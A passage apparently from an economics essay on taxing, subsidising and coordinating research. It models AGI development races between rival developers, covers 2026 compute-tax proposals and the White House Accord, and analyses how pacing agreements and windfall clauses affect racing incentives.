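Here q is how many times as good each new version is as the last, m is the yearly rate of breakthroughs in each product if everybody worked in research, and r is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. If m is 0.15 and r is 0.05, the right-hand side is 4. The best policy is then to subsidize research if each version is between about 1.4 and 8.6 times as good as the one before, and to tax it otherwise.

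When improvements are very large, the profit taken from the old leader grows faster with their size than the benefit to buyers does. When they are very small, little research is worth doing, so a winner could expect to keep that profit for a long time.

Other assumptions lead to different rules. Segerstrom's 1998 model assumes that inventors find the easiest ideas first, so research gets harder over time. According to *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, Li's (1998) comment on that model, the model supports subsidising small improvements and taxing large ones.

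In Segerstrom's model, buyers spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of product, but Li lets an improved product also draw customers from other industries. Once an improvement is large enough, the winner can ignore competition from the old version and charge the price it prefers. A still larger improvement doesn't raise the winner's profit margin, so firms may do too little research on big advances. Li finds that taxes are best only for medium-sized improvements, if at all. Subsidies are best for every size if, for example, people are patient enough or buyers switch easily enough between products.

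| Model | Small improvements | Medium improvements | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and Helpman | Tax | Subsidy | Tax |
| Segerstrom's 1998 model, as Li describes it | Subsidy | Depends on size | Tax |
| Li, less favourable conditions | Subsidy | Tax | Subsidy |
| Li, more favourable conditions | Subsidy | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| Şener | Tax | Subsidy | Tax |

A government that knew only the size of an improvement could not use these models to decide whether to tax the research behind it. Estimates based on real economies agree more closely. Şener modeled an economy in which research gets harder and market leaders hire lawyers and lobbyists to obstruct newcomers. With values chosen to match the United States, the best policy was a 15% research subsidy, and the best rate stayed between 5% and 25% across a range of plausible values. Using a later model in *Intel Economics*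 (2007), Segerstrom also found heavy subsidies best for plausible values.

In *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) used estimates of research's return to society to calculate that the best level of research spending is, conservatively, at least two to four times the actual level. If that is even roughly right, a tax on all research would be a serious mistake.

However, some of the growth models leave out duplicated research, an important source of waste. In Şener's model, doubling the research on a product doubles the chance of success at any moment, but in practice two laboratories may try the same thing at the same time. Governments can also subsidise research in general while charging for entry to a particular race. With a 15% subsidy in the entry example, each laboratory's cost falls from 30 to 25.5. A charge of 18 would still keep the second laboratory out,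 and the first would expect a profit of 16.5.

### Racing towards artificial general intelligence

Some AI companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. If rushing to build such a system makes it dangerous, taxing the research might be worthwhile even when the research would otherwise benefit society. Whether the tax reduces the danger depends on how developers respond.

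One way to study this is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. Let a team spend x and its rival y. In one version, the team's chance of building a dominant AGI is

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is the best chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

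If the prize is 100, a is 0.4 and b is 10, the team will keep spending until the total reaches 30. At that point it has a 30% chance of winning, which just covers its costs. A rival whose a is 0.35 would lose money once total spending passed 25, so it stays out and only the most capable team races.

This result depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team tried to maximize its profit, it would spend only about 4 in this example, which would allow the weaker team to compete by spending about 21. Total spending would fall from 30 to 25, but two teams would be racing, and the weaker one would do most of the research.

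An intermediate prize, such as the commercial value of an advanced AI that falls short of dominance, increases spending in this model. Suppose the intermediate prize is worth 20 and the team's best chance of ending up with it is 50%. The team then spends 40 instead of 30, and its chance of building the dominant system rises from 30% to 32%. Second prizes in the spending formula reduced spending with two racers because the loser received one regardless of what it had spent. Here, a team must do research to get the intermediate prize, so the prize makes research more profitable.

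One proposal based on this model is for governments to offer intermediate prizes through public procurement, by buying advanced but non-dominant AI that meets certain safety requirements. Procurement could also help teams coordinate. But an intermediate prize makes the dominant system more likely, so the policy would reduce danger only if the safety requirements prevented more of it than the extra research created.

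The same proposal includes a tax on the winner that rises with how unsafe its system is. Because the tax falls on the prize with no deduction for costs, it reduces research. At a rate of 50%, the team in the example spends 10 instead of 30, and at 75% it gives up. A developer that expected a lower rate for a safer system would have a reason to choose the safer design.

The government would have to judge safety correctly and still be able to collect the tax from a company with a dominant AGI. The tax would also come too late if the system had already caused a catastrophe. Procurement is stronger on this point, because a buyer can check a system before paying for it.

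*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, splitting a fixed total of resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed, so AGI is riskier when it arrives.

Their most important result for a research tax is that the effect of each firm's resources on safety depends on how many firms there are. More resources always bring AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below a critical level, more resources also make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe once somebody builds it, so a restriction can make it more dangerous. Above that level, a restriction can reduce the danger.

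A restriction could backfire by reducing safety work. For example, two firms might each have a budget of 100 and put 60 into speed and 40 into safety. If the government cut each budget to 80 and the firms then put 52 into speed, AGI would arrive later, but each firm's safety work would fall from 40 to 28. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual split would depend on the firms' incentives.

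The critical number of firms is also the point above which firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the research, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, a cautious public AI project would also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private developers to slow down.

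A regulator would therefore need to know whether an industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number. Counting developers isn't enough, because the critical number depends on what firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and they may disagree about both. The model gives a reason to treat a tax on all of a developer's resources differently from a tax on speed alone. A tax that exempted safety work would make safety cheaper compared with speed, but it would also give developers a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

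*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that competition can force firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even when they expect to be worse off for it. It proposes holding developers liable for the harm their systems cause, which amounts to a charge on unsafe deployment rather than on research.

The paper argues that liability for smaller accidents also reduces the chance of an existential one, which liability seems poorly suited to prevent directly because no courts would be left to enforce it. Its reasoning is that both have the same cause, a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended, so a developer that takes more care to avoid paying for smaller accidents guards against both. This is plausible for failures that could show up at either scale, but it doesn't help with one that appears only in a very capable system.

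### Proposals to tax computing power

Computing power is attractive to tax because it requires data centres, which are harder to hide than an idea or a change of research plan. Calls for such a tax grew in 2026, mostly from people who wanted it to pay for AI's effects on workers and communities. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots.

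In August 2026, staff working for Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to tax data centres' gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. A company that trains AI in its own data centre pays itself nothing, so it has no receipts to tax. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) would therefore assign the largest operators a minimum figure for receipts, based on the cost of their equipment, rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin.

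For these companies, the tax would work much like the tax on research outlays in the table, but at a much lower rate. At 3%, with an assumed margin of 20%, it would add 3.6% to the cost of computing power. Even if racers spent money only on computing power, each would reduce its research only from 25 units to 24.1.

Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes several bills from the same summer:

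- Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with a capacity of more than one megawatt.
- Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at a rate linked to unemployment.
- Senator Mark Warner proposed ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres.

Salinas expects the electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. According to Senate staff, the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. The tax would equal about 0.25% of that, so it would hardly slow them. Casar's tax would fall on certain uses of AI, so it is closer to a tax on the prize than a tax on research.

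The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that no AI tax can both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax. This is a good objection to relying on an AI tax to fund public spending, but a weaker one to taxing a pure race. In the spending formula, a 300% tax on outlays cuts each racer's research from 25 to 6.25 and raises 37.5, more than the 100% tax does, because the racers' total outlay, including tax, stays the same. However, the formula assumes that the prize is fixed and nobody can avoid the tax.

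Critics also object to taxing an input at all. The newsletter article *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* calls a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, such as raising output and avoiding deadweight loss. ITIF expects it to slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. These are strong arguments against using the tax simply to raise money, but they don't settle whether to tax spending that mostly helps one firm win a prize its rival would otherwise have won. A general compute tax would, however, also fall on hospitals, small businesses and researchers who aren't racing anyone.

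A tax on gross receipts can also be very heavy for a business with thin margins. Michel (2026) criticises Wyden's plan on these grounds in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. If a data centre earns 100 and has costs of 98, a 3% tax on receipts takes 3, which is one and a half times its profit of 2. The operator would have to raise its prices or close. A company that trains AI in its own data centres could absorb the cost more easily, so the tax might favour the largest developers over those that rent data centres.

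### Relabelling, relocation and foreign rivals

Racers can avoid part of a research tax by labeling some of their research spending as something else. If they could disguise 40% of it, a 100% tax would raise the average cost of research by only 60%, and each of two racers would spend 15.6, compared with 12.5 if they could disguise none. Developers could avoid a tax on training AI models this way, because they can use the same chips to train a model and to run it for customers. Taxing all computing power would prevent this but would make AI more expensive for everyone who uses it.

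The definitions in a tax law can create similar opportunities. According to the Tax Foundation, Warner's bill counts a facility as an AI data centre if it uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI, so a company might spread its AI work across several buildings to stay below that level. Facilities with a high enough environmental rating would keep the tax break, which may be good environmental policy but would let their developers race just as hard.

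Developers could also buy more of whatever the government doesn't tax. If computing power makes up half the cost of research, a 100% tax on it raises the total cost by at most half, so each racer does at least 16.7 units. The total cost rises less if developers can hire more researchers to find methods that need less computing.

Companies can avoid the tax entirely by moving abroad. The Tax Foundation warns that Warner's and Wyden's plans might both drive data-centre investment overseas, because neither covers foreign investment. The Senate staff proposed taxing data centres in space but left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers.

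A racer may have a strong reason to move abroad to avoid a tax, even if the tax wouldn't reduce its profit when everyone pays it. With a 100% tax on outlays, each of two racers has an expected profit of 25, the same as with no tax. If one moves to a country without the tax, its expected profit rises to about 44, while the other's falls to 11. The second racer would then gain 14 by moving too. Unless moving costs more than these gains, both leave and race as hard as they did before the tax.

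A foreign rival that never paid the tax has the same advantage. In the example, the taxed racer spends 11 on research and its foreign rival 22. Total research falls from 50 to 33, so the tax still slows the race, and the rival doesn't speed up in response. But the taxed racer's chance of winning drops from one half to one third. A government that cares which country gets AGI first may reject this, especially if it thinks the foreign developer is less careful.

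Taxing both racers at the same rate keeps their chances equal. Only a few countries do most of the world's advanced AI research, so an agreement on a common tax rate would not need many members at first. But with so few developers, one large country that stayed out could give its own companies an advantage over taxed rivals and offer those rivals somewhere to move.

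## Coordinating research and agreeing on its pace

A research tax needs a government to collect it, but rivals can cut waste by agreement, through what economists call coordinated research. In its weakest form, they share their findings early. They can also pool their results or run joint projects on a shared budget. The strongest form is a single limit on research pace that binds every developer in a race. Closer cooperation also gives rivals more chances to collude at their customers' expense.

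### Publishing sooner

A firm wastes less on a solved problem if it learns of the solution early. Until late 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing.

The economists Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared US patents from before and after the change with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. Other inventors began to cite the US patents sooner and more often. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer firms were working on something a rival had already claimed. Lück and co-authors counted how often an earlier application blocked a later one and also found less duplication after the law. But Hegde and co-authors found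 that firms in fields with long waits for a patent increased their research, presumably because they now had more to build on.

Publishing patent applications after 18 months is too late to prevent duplication in the closest races, such as the one between Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter, which filed eight months apart. To avoid it, rivals would have to share plans or partial results, and few will do so without getting something in return.

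### One owner for two laboratories

In the earlier entry example, two laboratories each paid 30 for a 60% chance at a patent worth 100, and their combined expected profit was 24.

A joint venture that owned both laboratories would do better by starting one project and turning to the second only if the first failed. The chance of success would still be 84%, but the second project would go ahead only 40% of the time. Expected spending would therefore fall from 60 to 42, and expected profit would rise from 24 to 42.

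The drawback is the delay if the first project fails. The partners consider their own losses from the delay but not everyone else's, so they may wait when society would be better off if both laboratories started at once.

### When results leak to rivals

Cooperation can also raise research spending. The economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed in 1988 that its effect depends on how much of each firm's research leaks to its rival, and Kamien, Muller and Zang extended the analysis to joint ventures in 1992. In their models, research lowers a firm's production costs, and the firms then compete for customers.

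A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores two effects on its rival. Research lowers the firm's costs, which lets it take sales from the rival. Ignoring this effect, called business stealing, leads the firm to do more research than is best for the two firms jointly. Any findings that leak also lower the rival's costs, and ignoring this leads the firm to do too little. Firms that set their budgets together count both effects, so they spend less than separate firms when little leaks and more when a lot does.

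The earlier pricing example can show how large the difference is. Two firms make a product at a cost of 2 a unit, and buyers buy 10 minus the price in units. Suppose research worth R lowers a firm's unit cost by the square root of 0.4 × R, where R includes any research that leaks from the other firm.

| Share of research that reaches the rival | Each spends, deciding alone | Price | Each spends, deciding together | Price |
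|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 4.15 | 0.35 | 4.42 |
| Half | 0.54 | 4.29 | 0.54 | 4.29 |
| All | 0.17 | 4.42 | 0.76 | 4.15 |

If no research leaks to rivals, firms that set a joint research budget cut their research by more than three quarters, and buyers pay more. The firms no longer compete through research, and they keep part of the saving as profit.

The last row also describes a joint venture whose partners pool all their results. If each partner still chooses its own contribution, each tries to free-ride on the other's research and spends only 0.17. If they agree on a budget, each spends 0.76. Buyers then pay 4.15, the same as when two firms work separately in secret, but the research costs half as much. Flamm and Wang report the same pattern in their review of these models in *SEMATECH Revisited*. A joint venture with agreed funding yields the most useful research, and one with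 voluntary funding yields the least.

All this assumes that the partners still compete on price. People who meet every month to plan research can easily discuss prices as well. If the partners in the last row charged the monopoly price, the price would rise from 4.15 to about 5.60, far above any other in the table. They could get a similar effect less openly by charging themselves a royalty on each unit that used their joint results.

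### What SEMATECH did to research spending

The best-studied American research consortium is SEMATECH, which 14 US chip makers founded in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US government paid nearly half. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and many sent engineers to work at the consortium's site in Texas. Members continued their own research, and SEMATECH sold no chips.

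Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether membership led firms to spend more on research that would benefit the whole industry, or less because they no longer repeated one another's work. They compared 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, including six of the 14 members. Relative to other firms, members cut their research spending by 1% to 1.8% of sales. A cut of 1.4% of sales would have saved about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mainly avoided duplication.

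Members' research spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but other firms' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimate therefore depends on members and non-members being comparable after adjusting for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and industry-wide changes. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members whether SEMATECH had affected their research spending. Of the five that replied, two said it had let them spend less and three said it had made no difference.

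When Flamm and Wang repeated the analysis, they found that 12 of the 71 firms had no direct part in chip production. They could not reproduce many of the published figures, and one estimated cut of 1.04 percentage points came out as 0.01. After they added more firms and five more years of data, some methods still showed a clear reduction while others showed no detectable effect. They think members probably spent somewhat less, but they put little trust in the estimates.

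Even if spending had certainly fallen, that would not prove that SEMATECH reduced waste. As the first row of the table shows, firms also spend less when they coordinate and little of their research leaks to rivals, and in that case their customers lose. Faster productivity growth among members would have suggested that the consortium was producing useful results, but the productivity data were too erratic to show whether growth had sped up. Members kept paying after the government stopped contributing in 1996, so they must have thought the consortium was worth its cost to them.

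SEMATECH did not slow its industry either. From 1992, one of its aims was to shorten the time between generations of chip technology. A joint venture can cut duplication while speeding up a race. If speed itself is the danger, as some people fear with AI, rivals have to agree on pace.

### Three AI developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that gets through this period sooner is more likely to become the commercial leader. But moving faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any one developer would ruin all three.

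In the main scenario, each developer spends half its computing power on capability research. The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A developer will accept another month's delay only if

**V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

V is how much the total danger over the period would fall if every developer took another month. N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth at the end. κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

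With three developers, r at 0.25% and π at one half, a developer that delays alone for a month loses 0.25% because its rewards arrive later and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. The danger falls by only a third as much as when all three delay, so V would have to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to make delaying alone worthwhile. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and none falls behind the others, so a month's delay is worthwhile if V is just 0.25%.

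| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with the prize's share cut from 50% to 25% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race in which each developer counts the harm to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
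| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The race is riskier than the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because each neglects the risk it imposes on the others. Removing the competition first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If developers first learn to count the harm to their rivals, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the competition then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm will take three times as much risk for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders, competition accounts for about 65% of the gap.

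The common rule in this model nearly halts development. It suits the developers because they are patient and the model leaves out their income along the way. The model also leaves out customers, who might object to waiting more than four extra years for better AI. When the rule can add at most a year of delay, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

Immediate publication works as well as the common rule. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would know that its own research moved everyone closer to danger. In practice, publication would take time, and the developer would have a head start until its findings came out. Developers could also withhold some research, and foreign rivals could read what was published.

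Restraint by a single developer achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves when it binds all three. If one developer slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

The developers could halve the prize's share of the industry's value by agreeing to split half the prize equally, whoever won. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than going from three developers to two would bring. It requires no limit on research. If the prize's share rose to 75% instead, the developers would do as much research as they could, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

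### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan then chose κ so that the developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, not whether it is that strong.

Lower risk makes the contest less important. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of others' risk would make the developers race at least as fast without a contest. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ leads them to choose a 50% share.

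The case for delay also depends on safety researchers using the time well. Each extra month lets them learn more but also adds a month of exposure to AI that is already dangerous. If they learned nothing, delay would only add exposure, and even the common rule would be for developers to go as fast as possible.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In Gan's model, developers choose their pace once and cannot respond to one another, which is one reason a voluntary pledge fails. If they could watch their rivals and react, they might hold back without a binding rule.

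*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Developing it further can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using what they already have is safe. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow.

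This cooperation can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and meanwhile the rival's research could still cause the disaster. If detection takes too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until the disaster happens. If detection is quick, they may still go too far because each hopes the other will stop first, but they don't wait long.

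Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm when the firms distrust each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. With the example's rates treated as yearly, the firms may both stop at the outset or may race for ever if detection takes more than about 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each firm loses little by continuing until it detects that its rival has stopped. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The example assumes a very high risk of disaster, about 63% in the first year, so the specific numbers of months are not a guide to real AI companies.

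In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and there is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Two firms can therefore avoid all risk by moving at the speed of safety research, a policy known as pacing. Whether they will do so depends on four numbers:

- α, the yearly rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit;
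- β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it;
- g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed;
- λ, the yearly risk of disaster once technology is ahead of safety, which is constant in the simplest case.

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at full speed is no longer worthwhile against a rival that always races. In between, either pacing or racing can last. If α is 40%, β is 30% and safety research moves at half speed, the two limits are 5% and 20%.

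A firm can secretly break an agreement if its rival sees only the products it releases. Suppose both firms discount the future at 15% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing survives if progress stays hidden for no more than 40 months when λ is 10%, but only 8 months when λ is 6%. A firm that cheats builds a lead while its progress is hidden and keeps it after the rival responds, so a smaller danger calls for closer monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving access to the companies' internal research to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

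Monitoring does not help when the yearly risk of disaster is below the 5% limit, because each firm would race even if it could see everything. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The public has more to lose, and might not accept a 4% yearly risk that both firms would take.

### Calls for pacing and the White House Accord

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people signed an open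 letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics reply that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

In August, the AI Futures Project had made a more specific proposal, in which outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap it. The group judged that this would lower the chance of catastrophe in its worked example from 75% to about 40%. Unlike a limit on research, a cap on risk lets a company go faster if it can show that its work is safe.

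The companies have so far agreed to a weaker measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to Gan, the accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

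The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The gain would be larger, but developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research rather than 50%. With the same safety effort and a common rule, the chance is 4%.

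### What US competition law permits

US law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal, whatever its purpose, but it is more lenient towards joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts judge a research venture by the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Partners that notify the government in time have to pay only the actual damage if they lose a lawsuit, instead of three times that amount. Congress later extended the act to joint production and the setting of technical standards.

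SEMATECH fitted this law well because its members shared some projects and kept competing in everything else. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict what the partners may research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect secrets they have shared, so it is a poor fit for a pact to slow research. AI companies that agreed among themselves to limit their research would not automatically be breaking the law, but they could not count on the Act to protect them.

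In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. AI developers who agreed to delay their work would have a better reason than the car makers did, but a court would still want to know whether they were protecting the public or their own profits.

The law firm Crowell & Moring says even the White House Accord may raise competition concerns, because the companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety and research pace from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Companies are also free to lobby for such a statute together.

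## Windfall clauses between AI developers

A developer can try to weaken the race without a pact on research pace by promising to give away part of what it wins. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a promise for companies that might earn extraordinary profits from AI. How much this would slow the race depends on who receives the money and whether anyone can make the winner pay.

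### What a signatory would owe

The clause measures a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues count a profit of about 1% of world output or more as a windfall. That threshold would have been about $860 billion in 2018. In their illustrative version, small payments start at a tenth of the threshold, and the rate rises in steps, as in an income tax.

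| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Owed on each extra dollar | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

In 2018 only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, earned enough to reach the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached the third.

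These rates are too low to slow a race much. In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Under the spending formula, promising a tenth of the prize to outsiders would reduce each of two racers' spending from 25 to about 22.5. A company would have to earn nearly 13% of world output before it gave away a quarter of its profit, and it would never give away half.

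Payments under a windfall clause depend on each year's profit, so a company could not deduct research it had paid for years earlier. The clause therefore works like a levy on the prize, unlike levies that allow research costs to be fully deducted, which leave research spending unchanged.

O'Keefe and colleagues also estimate the cost of signing. For a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, the promise would cost about $650 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue from this low figure that companies could afford to sign, and that signing would hardly reduce their incentive to innovate. If so, it would hardly reduce their incentive to race either. The clause would matter more to a company that expected most of its reward to come from a windfall.

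The clause's four main aims were to help people who lose their jobs to AI, spread the wealth more evenly, make the economic transition less disruptive and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. Slowing the race was not among them. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss racing mainly as a possible problem for the clause, because a company that signs might lose to one that doesn't. In a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) add that paying out the money worldwide could make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits.

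The 2020 report leaves open who would receive the money and sketches three possibilities. Experts could run a fund that makes grants to improve welfare around the world. A trust could hold the money in equal shares for every living person. Or a fund could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting companies influence how the money is spent, so that more of them will sign.

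### Who receives the money

Suppose two racers compete for a prize of 100, and each promises to give away 25 if it wins. The table shows how each racer's spending depends on who receives the 25.

| Who receives the 25 | Value to the winner | Value to the loser | Each racer spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Outsiders neither racer cares about | 75 | 0 | 18.75 |
| A fixed cause both value half as much as their own money | 87.5 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
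| The rival | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Causes the winner picks and values as much as its own money | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| The same, but the loser would pay 10 to prevent the gift | 100 | −10 | 27.5 |

Paying the rival narrows the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards twice as much as paying outsiders the same sum, because it lowers the winner's reward and raises the loser's by the same amount. It also raises each racer's expected profit from 25 to 37.5, so it may attract more racers, as a second prize does.

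If the recipients are fixed in advance, whether the racers like them does not affect spending. Each racer gets the same satisfaction from the gift whoever wins, so the prize spread stays at 75. If the winner can choose the recipients, that choice is part of the prize. A winner that values directing the gift as much as keeping the money loses nothing by giving it away, so the promise has no effect on the race.

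In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company's chief executive would in practice control the money given away under a windfall clause. Without a clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of the profit on anything. If the company gives away half its profit, the founder's own share falls to 5%, but he or she may also decide how to spend the donated 50%. The founder could not buy a yacht with that money but could support political and charitable projects, which many very rich people care about more.

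For each dollar the company gives away, this founder loses ten cents and gains control of a dollar. The clause therefore makes winning more attractive to any founder who values directing a dollar at more than ten cents. Suppose the founder values directing a dollar at fifty cents, and the company promises to give away 25 of a prize of 100. Winning is then worth 20 to the founder (7.5 in profit and 12.5 in influence), compared with 10 without the clause. If both companies had such founders, and each founder bore 10% of their company's research costs and set its budget alone, each company would spend 50 instead of 25.

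The clause could also make losing the race worse. Executives often own shares in rival companies through index funds, so they gain a little when a rival wins. Larks points out that the clause would reduce this gain, and that the winner might spend trillions on causes the loser opposes.

One reply is that all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches give the money to a separate body, which the chief executive wouldn't run. Larks answered in 2023 that no company known to have made such a promise had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over who ran one. Another suggestion was that the board of directors oversee the gifts. Larks expects a board to stop flagrant abuse, but not to overrule a chief executive on which charities deserve the money, especially where founders control most of the votes.

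Shareholders could instead direct the gifts in proportion to their holdings. Larks agrees that this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to race. But shareholders who already give to charity could give less of their own money, so the clause might make little difference to them.

### When developers gain speed by skipping safety work

Racers in the spending formula buy speed with money, whereas those in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gain it by taking less care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the 2016 model and finds that signing it could make every developer better off.

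Each developer has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every developer with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. At 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

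When the developers know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / e

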